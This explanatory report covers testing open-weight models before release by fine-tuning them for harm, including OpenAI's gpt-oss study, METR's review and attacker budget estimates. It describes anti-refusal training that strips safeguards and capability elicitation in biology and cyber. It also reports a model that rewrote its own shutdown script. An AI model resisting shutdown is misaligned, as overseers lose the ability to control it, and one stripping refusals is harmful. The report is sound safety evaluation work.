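# Training open-weight models into agents as a test before release

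## Why testers train a model before its weights are released

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. People can train it further after release, producing many other models that the developer will never see. Some developers and outside testers therefore do some of that further training themselves before release and evaluate the resulting models. Language models increasingly work as agents, which use tools to pursue a task over many steps and respond to what the tools return, so these tests increasingly need to include training a model to act as an agent.

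### What release gives away

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the program combines with the text it receives to produce the next piece of text. Training sets the weights, which hold what the model has learned. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the output, while a company with an open-weight model posts them for download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the weights of the larger gpt-oss model take up about 65 gigabytes, and the model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. People often call such models "open source", although most developers withhold the training data and code, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. The missing data and code make it harder to rebuild the model from scratch,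 but they don't prevent anyone from training it further.

Openness has benefits, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*: outside scrutiny, research that needs direct access to the parameters, local use with data too sensitive to leave the premises, and adaptation to languages that commercial developers neglect. They also call release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

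In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) drew the comparison. Deleting an open-weight model quickly does not help much either. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. By then several people had copies, and the model spread anyway (404 Media, *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*).

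The stakes depend on how capable open-weight models are, and the best of them are close behind the leading closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

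### What a test of the released version misses

Developers of closed models use separate filters to screen inputs and outputs, have staff watch for abuse, and train the model to refuse certain requests. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the filters or the monitoring. Only the trained refusals remain, and they are cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes early results in which one group undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large model from Meta, for under $200 of computing, and another did something similar with only about a hundred training examples.

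Deeper forms of removal have not been much harder to undo. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to erase a body of knowledge. They applied them to a small Llama model that had correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, then tried to recover the knowledge by searching for prompts and by altering the model. With one method, ELM, accuracy fell to 24%, about what guessing would give. The best prompts raised it to 38%, and the best alteration of the model raised it to 71%. A tester who had only typed questions into that model would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. One of the eight methods kept accuracy below 50% under every attack, but it left the models poor at writing fluent text.

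Che and colleagues conclude from this that tests that only vary the input give a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and that this bound can be very loose for open weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) likewise object that the usual reports on new open-weight models measure how often the released version refuses unsafe prompts, whereas determined attackers will modify that version.

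The unlearning experiment shows that outsiders can recover something the model once had. Further training can also give a model skills it did not have, or had only in a fragile form. The clearest example is the ability to work alone.

### From answering to acting

When a programmer uses a language model as a tool, the model answers when asked and the programmer does all the work between answers. For example, a user might report that a Python library crashes when it opens an empty file. The programmer finds the function that seems responsible, pastes it in and asks what is wrong, and the model replies with a corrected version. The programmer then decides whether the reply makes sense, puts the new code in the right place, runs the tests and asks the model again if something else has broken.

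An agent receives the bug report and a computer with the library on it. It searches for the code that opens files, reads two or three candidates, writes a short script that reproduces the crash, and changes a line. It then runs the tests, sees that the change has broken another function, revises the change and submits it. Most of the successful attempts that Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected on tasks of this kind in *SWE-Master* took between 20 and 60 such turns.

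Automated tests check the agent's submission. Song and colleagues count a task as solved only if the submission passes both the tests that failed because of the fault and the tests that passed before and should still pass. The agent must therefore repair the fault without breaking anything the tests cover.

A model can do well at the programmer's version of this task but poorly at the agent's, because the agent has to do more than know the fix. It also has to form valid commands, notice when an error message contradicts its theory, keep track of what it has tried, and recognise when to stop. A mistake in any of these can make all the later steps useless.

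### Learning from success and failure

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, and its environment responds with a new situation and a reward. The agent then changes to collect more reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this standard loop to language models.

The agent's policy is how it chooses actions, and here the policy is the language model itself. Given the history *h* of everything the agent has read and done so far, the model with weights *θ* assigns a probability π_θ(*a* | *h*) to each possible next action *a*. An action is a piece of text, often a command. The environment consists of the task, the computer, the tools and the scoring. It carries out the command and returns the output, which is added to the history. A rollout, written *τ*, is one complete attempt, from the bug report until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on the number of steps. A verifier,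 the program or judge that decides whether the attempt succeeded, turns the rollout into a reward R(*τ*). For a bug report, the verifier can be the test suite, with a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails.

Training then adjusts the weights to maximise the expected reward:

J(θ) = E_{τ∼π_θ} [ R(τ) ]

The right-hand side is the average reward over the rollouts that the current policy would produce. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this average is the probability that the model solves a task drawn from the training set. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give a more general form, which adds up the rewards from each step and gives later ones less weight. They also show how this form differs from older reinforcement learning on language models, in which each episode was one prompt and one response, so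 the model never had to deal with the consequences of an earlier move.

A single success is weak evidence about which choices were good, because the task may have been easy. Training programs therefore usually run the same task several times and compare the attempts. If three of ten attempts pass, the update makes the choices in those three more likely and the choices in the other seven less likely. If all ten pass or all ten fail, the comparison provides no basis for favoring some choices over others.

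An outsider with suitable tasks and a reliable verifier can improve a model by training it on its own attempts, without worked solutions or a stronger model to copy from. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They first trained the model on its own attempts that had passed the tests, then ran two stages of reinforcement learning with ten attempts per task. They evaluated it on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults, and on newer tasks kept out of training.

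| Model | SWE-bench Verified, average single attempt | SWE-bench Verified, at least one success in ten | Held-out June tasks, average single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.6% |
| After training on its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% | 21.0% |
| After the first reinforcement learning stage | 35.7% | 54.6% | 31.2% |
| After the second stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 31.7% |

The released model solved 31% of the benchmark at least once in ten tries. After training, it solved an average of 39% in a single try. Running the released model ten times would therefore not have shown how well it could perform after training.

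Outsiders who have a stronger model to copy from can go further. Song and colleagues started with a smaller Qwen model that solved less than 10% of the same benchmark. Training it on successful attempts by two stronger open-weight models raised its score to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.4%. But both starting models were weak agents, so these gains are a poor guide to how much a model would improve if its developer had already trained it heavily to use tools. For that reason, Wallace and colleagues expected further training of gpt-oss to bring only targeted improvements.

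### Scaffolding, anti-refusal training and capability training

Testers use "elicitation" to mean any effort to bring out the most a model can do. The term covers activities that testers use to answer different questions, and a report that mixes them is hard to interpret.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Adding one doesn't change the weights, but it can have a very large effect on the score. Golubev and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b in their own scaffold, and it solved 22.8% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reports 62.4% for the same model at its highest reasoning setting and 47.9% at its lowest. The software and settings around the model probably account for most of that difference, so a tester with a poor scaffold may underestimate what the model can do.

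Anti-refusal training makes a model comply with requests it was taught to decline. A model that refuses a task scores zero, even if it is able to do it, so testers remove the refusals to see what the model can already do.

Capability training aims to make the model better at the tasks themselves, for example by reinforcement learning in environments from the domain of concern. It is the only method available to testers that shows what further training adds to the model's ability to act alone. To isolate that gain, the tester has to use the same scaffold before and after training and a baseline model that no longer refuses. Otherwise, a higher score may come from fewer refusals and be mistaken for new skill. Wallace and colleagues report that both contributed when they trained gpt-oss on biology.

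The boundary between what training adds and what a better scaffold could add is not sharp. Golubev and colleagues found that their model's main problem at the start was badly formed commands, and much of the first round of training went into fixing this. A more forgiving scaffold might have produced some of the same gains without changing the weights, but it could hardly have supplied what the model learned in later rounds.

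### The test in outline

The evaluator, which may be the developer's own staff, a hired tester or a government institute, first sets a budget of computing, money and working time. This budget determines what kind of outsider the test can represent. The evaluator then builds or collects environments in the domain of concern, sets some tasks aside, and trains the model being considered for release on the rest. Afterwards, the evaluator measures the model on the held-out tasks with and without the extra training and reports both scores, along with the budget, the scaffold and how refusals were handled.

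The evaluator wants to know the highest score that outsiders could reach on the held-out tasks with a model made from the candidate on a given budget. The score of the evaluator's own trained model is a lower bound on this, though a tighter one than the candidate's score before training. Someone with the same budget and better ideas could make a model that scores higher.

### Where the idea came from

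OpenAI was hesitant to release GPT-2 in 2019, so it published progressively larger versions and watched for misuse after each. Developers can learn from releases this way only while the early versions are harmless. Fine-tuning studies from 2023 onward showed how easily a model could be changed once its weights were public, but most were by academics working on models that had already been released.

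In a comment to a US government inquiry into open weights, OpenAI (2024) argued that rigorous assessment before release should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. It wanted such assessments only for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, because testing smaller ones could take up much of their budget and discourage newcomers. Che and colleagues reached a similar position by drawing on safety engineering, where builders design for loads several times greater than normal. They noted that Meta did not mention this kind of tampering in its published accounts of testing Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release.

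OpenAI followed its own advice in August 2025 by training gpt-oss for harm as a test before release, which it called malicious fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now lists deliberately retraining a model for harm before release among the tests that researchers should develop.

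## What developers have done so far

OpenAI explained most of the choices behind its test of gpt-oss. The company tracks three kinds of severe risk, each with a threshold called "High": biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could already get, towards making known biological threats. OpenAI first checked that the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b fell below High in all three categories. It then asked whether outsiders could train the model up to High in biology or cyber, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

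### The adversary OpenAI assumed

In their study at OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues imagined a technically skilled group with strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data on harmful subjects, and a large computing budget (they suggest seven figures in dollars). The group could do a great deal of further training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

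That is a generous budget. According to OpenAI, the main training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At an illustrative two dollars an hour, the run would have cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The imagined group could therefore spend about as much on changing the model as OpenAI spent on computing for that run, and a lack of expertise would be a large part of what stopped it from building its own. But Wallace and colleagues do not report what their runs cost, so it is unclear whether the test used a budget of this size or a fraction of it.

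To play the adversary, the team also trained gpt-oss with the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models and with the company's most effective internal techniques. An outsider would lack those techniques but would not have to finish before a release date.

### Refusals and biology

All the training started from a checkpoint, a copy of the model that OpenAI saved shortly before finishing gpt-oss-120b. The team continued reinforcement learning with new tasks and rewards. This preserves most of the model's reasoning ability, which cruder retraining can damage.

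In anti-refusal training, the team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The team measured this version separately in the later experiments, so readers can see how much of a gain came from compliance alone.

For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing raises scores on these evaluations. The training material included public and internal question sets, browsing tasks from OpenAI's Deep Research product, and the anti-refusal data. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team also had o3, OpenAI's strong closed reasoning model, insert errors into existing protocols for gpt-oss to find.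 Wallace and colleagues say a novice probably lacks the expertise to assemble some of this material.

Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. The largest jump was on a set of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, where the released model scored zero because it always refused. Human experts score about 20% on these questions, and the trained model scored higher. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even with the extra data. The trained model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more evaluations with OpenAI, and the trained model did about as well as o3 on average.

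The team reports that most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The biology run is therefore good evidence that testing the released version would have been misleading, but weaker evidence about how much training can improve a model's skills.

Wallace and colleagues also looked for other easy gains in two smaller experiments. Asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not help. They also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on about twice as much biology-related text. After the same anti-refusal training, the two did about equally well on biology. Removing some of that text from the training data had apparently not weakened gpt-oss much, which suggests that an outsider might gain little by training it on the missing text, though the researchers did not try this.

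### Security challenges in a terminal

The security run is closer to a test of agent training because the model had to act over many steps. It used a terminal with security software installed to work on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player finds a hidden piece of text, the flag, by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program or system. Success is easy to verify because the player has either found the flag or not.

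The team kept the tasks for training, for deciding when to stop, and for the final score apart:

| Tasks | Use |
|---|---|
| 264 high-school, collegiate and uncategorised challenges | Training |
| Cybench, a public benchmark, minus overlapping challenges | Deciding when to stop training |
| Professional challenges | Final measurement |
| Five cyber ranges, four easy and one medium | Final measurement |

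A cyber range is an emulated network that the model has to explore, chaining several steps together. It takes longer and is harder than a single challenge, but it is simpler than a real company's systems.

The model also had a web browser, so it could have cheated by looking up published solutions to old challenges. The team had o3 search for sites that carried solutions or source code, and blocked them all. They then blocked any page containing the flag or, in most cases, the name of the challenge. They saw no cheating through the browser.

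Training raised the score on professional challenges slightly, but chance could explain the increase. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. On the cyber ranges, all the models scored zero unless the team gave them hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the contrast with biology partly to anti-refusal training and browsing, which had helped more there. The released model never refused the security tasks, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. Browsing added almost nothing because, even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%.

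The team then trained gpt-oss on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, both in their original wording and as reworded by gpt-oss. They also had the model propose several next commands at each step and choose the best. None of these methods gained more than four percentage points.

An attacker could also simply try again. To estimate how far this would go, the team fitted a curve to the share of professional challenges that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts:

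pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *α* describes how similar the attempts are. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is smaller, the model tends to fail in the same way each time, so later attempts add less. On this curve, the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the challenges. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on another organisation's network probably could not.

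### The skill nobody trained for

When the team looked at why the model failed, they found few gaps in its knowledge of security. The model misjudged how long commands would take and waited on slow ones. It sent tool calls in the wrong format, ignored hints, abandoned promising approaches and guessed at the flag. Wallace and colleagues call these failures of general agentic capability. They find it unsurprising that security training did not fix them, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to act as an agent.

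Self-improvement is the category in OpenAI's framework closest to this general ability, and OpenAI did no extra training for it. The team judged that gpt-oss was far from High in this category and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to help much, because the original training had included many software engineering and research tasks. OpenAI did test the released and anti-refusal versions on such tasks, and both were below High.

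No run aimed to improve gpt-oss's autonomy, its general ability to carry out long tasks, for instance by rewarding it for managing its time or recovering from a mistake. The security run used agentic reinforcement learning, with rollouts, tools and a verifier, but the team chose its tasks for their security content. Weak autonomy limited the result, and the study shows that training on a few hundred security challenges did not fix it. The effect of training aimed at autonomy remains an open question.

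One reason to think the team guessed right is that, by OpenAI's own figures, gpt-oss-120b already did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as Song and colleagues' smaller Qwen model did after all its training. But some of the failures look fixable with training, such as the badly formed commands that Golubev and colleagues mostly eliminated in their first round. And 264 challenges is a small training set for habits as general as patience and planning. Whether the team was right depends on whether OpenAI's earlier training had already made the easy gains, which a single run on varied long tasks could have tested directly.

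This matters more for later models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that agencies ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, through a simulated network attack, and it reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which the agencies considered the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026, reached step 11. The leading American models averaged 28.5. The exercise differs from OpenAI's ranges, so the results cannot be compared directly, but an open-weight model that gets this far on its own has little or none of the weakness that made gpt-oss look safe in 2025.

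### How far the comparison reaches

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the results, concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training, and OpenAI released the model. The conclusion relies on comparisons with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High, and with other open-weight models.

The second comparison is uneven because the team trained gpt-oss but did not train the rival models, among them DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, or give them the same tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates the worst those models could do. The bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it probably is, which strengthens the finding that its release added little. They partly corrected for the bias by testing Perplexity's Deep Research product, which they take to be DeepSeek R1 with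 a browser and perhaps some training.

Most of the other shortcomings the team lists suggest instead that the test was too weak. The training data was small and patchy. For example, it covered cryptography challenges well but contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. The scaffolds were basic, although earlier work had shown that splitting a job among several sub-agents can raise scores. The team did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Some evaluations, especially in cyber, had confidence intervals several points wide, so the team could have missed a small real gain.

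They also warn against relying only on comparisons with earlier open-weight models. A series of releases can reach High even if each model only slightly exceeds the last. A developer therefore has to assess how dangerous the candidate is in itself, as well as how much risk it adds to what is already available.

### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method before release. One was METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do on their own. METR read an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and records of evaluations in which OpenAI had applied the method to o4-mini. It then met OpenAI's researchers and sent recommendations, which OpenAI took into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. METR did not train or test gpt-oss itself.

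OpenAI set the limits of the review. It would consider proposals for bringing out dangerous capabilities or adding evaluations if they concerned catastrophic risk and the team could carry them out within 14 business days using obtainable data. That excludes most work on building new environments, and probably any long training run. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider what a better-funded group could do, such as a biology company that retrained the model heavily and published the result for others to build on.

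METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR counts eight as adopted and one more as partly addressed. The eight are five of the seven proposals on elicitation, two of the six on additional evaluations, and one of the three requests for information. They do not include the single proposal on mitigation. OpenAI therefore changed its training method more than its set of tests in response.

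Some of the changes were substantial. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols, because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. A candidate that passed it might have moved OpenAI towards a rating of High. METR asked for checks on the test, and OpenAI replaced an earlier version that had overstated performance and reran all the models. METR also asked for training data closer to the test, and OpenAI added the protocols with inserted errors. Without that data, the failure to reach expert level on ProtocolQA would have been much weaker evidence.

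OpenAI partly addressed one request, in which METR asked what result would count as High and why. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. In the published study, it describes the decision as holistic, also weighing threat models and safeguards. Outside readers can therefore check how OpenAI trained the model and what it scored, but not how close those scores were to the threshold.

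METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its account before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions. At OpenAI's request, it made one material cut, removing a reference to differences between the draft study and the published one from a passage about the thresholds. OpenAI regards its drafts as confidential. The account is still critical in places, which suggests that the review did not restrict METR heavily, but readers have only METR's description of what it left out.

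### Inkling

Thinking Machines, an AI company that runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, tested two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before their release in 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company credits OpenAI with the framework for its fine-tuning work and describes its study as an attempt to elicit worst-case capabilities.

Thinking Machines describes narrower training than OpenAI's. It fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capability. The variants offered no new help on these tasks and stayed comparable to existing open-weight models. The company describes no training on biology or security tasks, and none to make the models more capable agents. It gives no scores or budget for the study.

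This is anti-refusal training, so it cannot show what the model would learn from practice. The lack of a test for this is a little surprising in Inkling's case, because Thinking Machines presents Inkling as a model for people to customise and lists its "capacity for customization" among the things that might make harmful capability easier to use.

Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. Thinking Machines does not mention any of them training the model. None found capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Those that looked at safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing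 open-weight models.

Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk, partly because neither model was at the frontier and people could already download models that were as strong or stronger in the dangerous areas. Skipping capability training is defensible for a model well behind its rivals, since an outsider would do better to start from one of those rivals. This argument weakens as a developer's models catch up, and Thinking Machines says it will have to change its approach when its own models do.

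### DeepSeek's short-lived policy

DeepSeek, a Beijing developer of open-weight models, posted a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. By the next day the company had taken it down, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, whose article *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) is based on copies that users had saved. Guancha gives no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek still intends to follow the policy as written.

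Under the policy, DeepSeek would approve online services and downloadable weights separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It would place each candidate model in one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek could release a model under ordinary procedures if it was weaker in an area than the best existing open-weight model. A model that matched or beat the best open-weight model but trailed the leading closed models would need further analysis, protective measures and approval from an ethics committee. If a model equalled the leading closed models, DeepSeek could release it only after documenting a safety margin below its red lines. The company would set these boundaries by expert judgement, without fixed numerical limits.

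DeepSeek added a test for open weights that it calls guardrail-free evaluation, in which it would switch off the safety filters on its servers and test the model again. Reports differ on which models this covers. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and Guancha, it applies to open-weight candidates in general, while Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists it among the conditions for the middle tier.

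Models can show more unsafe behaviour when tested without filters. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a safety organisation, to evaluate its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the results in late November. In one test, the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time with them off, ChinaTechNews reports.

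But none of these reports mentions any training. As they describe it, the guardrail-free test does not change the weights, so a model that had learned to refuse would still refuse. DeepSeek's version measures what a user gets by downloading the model and running it unchanged. Thinking Machines went further with Inkling by training it to stop refusing, and OpenAI went further still by training for skill.

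The omission could also affect which tier a model is placed in. Suppose a candidate scores just below the strongest open-weight model on cyber-attacks, but a few weeks of training would raise its score well above that model's. If DeepSeek tests only the unchanged candidate, the candidate falls into the lowest tier and does not get the extra analysis. Training it first could move it up a tier, but a fair comparison would then require training the reference model too, which OpenAI also did not do.

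According to Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, DeepSeek would first ask whether a model has a dangerous capability and then whether it is inclined to use it. This distinction is useful for an online service but offers much less reassurance for open weights, because an outsider can train a model to have that inclination. The policy's definition of loss of control does at least include self-replication and self-improvement, which are autonomous abilities that OpenAI left out of its training.

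### Removing a skill before release

Some developers now try to make the weights themselves less useful to attackers. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce the cyber-attack capability of their advanced models because of the risks of open release.

A developer who limits a model's skill by leaving material out of the training data has a particular reason to train the model on some of that material before release, because doing so shows how quickly the skill comes back. The protection will be brief if a small training run restores the skill, but the developer has evidence that it will last if even a large run fails.

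Filtering may work better for some subjects than others. Thinking Machines suggests that it could work in biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific findings that a model learns from particular documents. It also warns that a capable model might work out what the filter removed. That problem seems greater for hacking. If models are held back mainly by the weaknesses OpenAI saw in gpt-oss, such as poor planning and clumsy tool use, an outsider could make a model better at hacking by training it on ordinary software tasks, without any of the material the developer removed.

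## Deciding whose effort the test should imitate

When an evaluator reports that further training did not make a model dangerous, readers need to know the budget the evaluator assumed, because a model could easily look safe at a small budget and dangerous at a large one. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, assumed an attacker with under $36 of computing, while OpenAI assumed one with a seven-figure budget.

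One of METR's six urgent recommendations to OpenAI was to spell out what the test assumed about an adversary's computing resources, expertise and access to data. OpenAI did so in the published study. But it did not specify how long the adversary's work could take or whether the adversary had help from a stronger model, although OpenAI's own team used o3 to make some of its training data.

### The parts of a budget

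Two groups with the same amount of money can start with very different resources, so a usable budget covers compute, data and environments, skill, calendar time, training software, and help from stronger models.

Environments can cost as much as compute, which is the processor time used to generate rollouts and update the weights. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that sell environments. Most of the prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, so a thousand tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Outsiders avoid much of this expense if somebody has already published suitable tasks.

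The work also takes both the skill to keep a training run stable and enough knowledge of the subject to write tasks worth training on. One founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge matters more than machine learning skill for writing tasks.

Spending more money shortens a project only up to a point, because each step of reinforcement learning builds on the one before. The AI company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 Nvidia H200 processors, and each step still took about 25 minutes, as Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues report in *INTELLECT-3* (2025). At that rate, 300 steps take about five days.

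Training software is easy to overlook because large developers already have it. Senghaas and colleagues found that small numerical differences between the program that generates rollouts and the one that updates the weights could crash a run after several days. They found a fix and published their training software, prime-rl, so other groups do not have to solve the same problem.

A stronger model can write training data or supply successful attempts for the tested model to copy. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 partly on text that DeepSeek-R1 had produced. Wei and colleagues rule out such help because it obscures which model contributed the risk. Ruling it out is reasonable if the outsider could use the stronger model instead, but less reasonable if that model is closed and its developer watches for abuse, because copying its work can move some of its skill into a model that nobody monitors.

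These parts matter for how far a reassuring result extends. Write the whole budget as a list of six quantities, *b*, and let S(*b*) be the best held-out score that someone with that budget could reach with the candidate. Nobody has to use everything they have, so extra resources cannot lower the best possible score:

if b′ ≤ b in every part, then S(b′) ≤ S(b)

A low value of S(*b*) therefore reassures us about a poorer outsider only if that outsider has no more of *any* part of *b*. OpenAI's test used excellent software but allowed little time, and METR's suggestions had to be feasible within 14 business days. The test doesn't cover a biology company with worse software and two years to work, even if that company spends less on computing. The evaluator's score is also only a lower bound on S(*b*).

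### Four kinds of outsider

Real projects provide some of the figures needed to describe outsiders. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits, a plausible computing budget for a small team. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the research organisation RAND, gives the group size, time and total budget for five classes of attacker, ranging from one person with several days and $1,000 to a thousand specialists with several years and $1 billion. RAND uses these classes for people who steal secrets from AI companies, so they are only an analogy for people who retrain models.

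| Part of the budget | Hobbyist | Skilled small team | Funded company | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 8 hours on one H100, under $36 (Wei and colleagues) | $50,000 of hosted training (illustrative, from the Thinking Machines grant limit) | 512 H200s for two months (Senghaas and colleagues) | Part of a total of $10 million to $1 billion (RAND, by analogy) |
| Data and environments | 54 public tasks (Wei and colleagues) | 50 bought tasks, $10,000–$100,000 (illustrative, at Barber and Denain's prices) | Over 70,000 problems, largely from existing collections (Senghaas and colleagues) | 5,000 commissioned tasks, $1–10 million (illustrative, at the same prices) |
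| Skill | One person who can run published code (illustrative) | Ten experienced professionals (RAND, by analogy) | 22 named authors (Senghaas and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 specialists (RAND, by analogy) |
| Calendar time | Several days (RAND, by analogy) | Several months (RAND, by analogy) | Two months (Senghaas and colleagues) | One year or more (RAND, by analogy) |
| Training software | A free public library (Wei and colleagues) | A hosted service (illustrative) | Its own, since published (Senghaas and colleagues) | Anything public, plus its own (illustrative) |
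| Stronger models | None (Wei and colleagues) | One open-weight model to copy from (illustrative) | DeepSeek-R1 (Senghaas and colleagues) | Several open-weight and closed models (illustrative) |

The outsiders can't simply be ranked from weak to strong. The small team has more time than the company took, and a state might have hundreds of security experts but nobody who has kept a large reinforcement learning run going. An evaluator can also combine entries from different columns. For example, a small team with access to a large published collection of environments is realistic and probably more worrying than the table suggests.

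### What an attacker can do for $36

Wei and colleagues, a Princeton-led group, wanted to know how far an attacker could improve an agent with very little computing and no outside help. One reason was a California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have extended a model's regulation to versions that others fine-tuned using no more than a set amount of computing.

They ran Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct in a public scaffold from New York University. Their main tasks came from InterCode CTF, a collection of 100 capture-the-flag challenges written for high-school students. They dropped ten faulty challenges and divided the rest by difficulty into 54 for development and 36 for testing. With up to 20 rounds of commands per attempt, the unmodified agent solved an average of 58% of the test challenges.

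The researchers then tried five ways to improve it:

- making more attempts at each task;
- allowing more rounds in each attempt;
- having the model read its last failed attempt and write advice for the next one;
- training the model on its own successes;
- having the model redesign its workflow, the sequence of planning and tool use that the scaffold imposes, and keeping the design that did best on the development tasks.

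Only self-training changes the weights. Repeated attempts and written advice help only where failure has no lasting effect. If a login page locks after several wrong guesses, for example, the success rate of a single attempt matters most.

With eight hours on one H100, which cost under $36 at Amazon's prices, the best method raised the share of test challenges solved from 58% to over 81% by giving the agent written advice. But the 58% came from one attempt at each challenge, and the 81% came from ten. After ten attempts, the agent with advice had solved an average of 29.30 of the 36 challenges, and the agent that simply tried again had solved 29.01. Most of the gain therefore came from repetition, which does not require the attacker to improve anything.

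Self-training added much less, if it added anything. The researchers ran the agent once on the development tasks, kept the 33 attempts that found the flag, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them, without reinforcement learning. Collecting the attempts, training the model and testing the result took 7.1 of the eight processor-hours. Wei and colleagues report that the model did better than the original on the test challenges after five passes through this data. But their failure counts don't show an improvement. The agent failed 16.2 challenges in an average run before training, 16.8 after five passes and 16.6 after ten. A separate set of runs with the untrained agent averaged 15.1 failures, so ordinary variation in these counts is larger than any effect of training.

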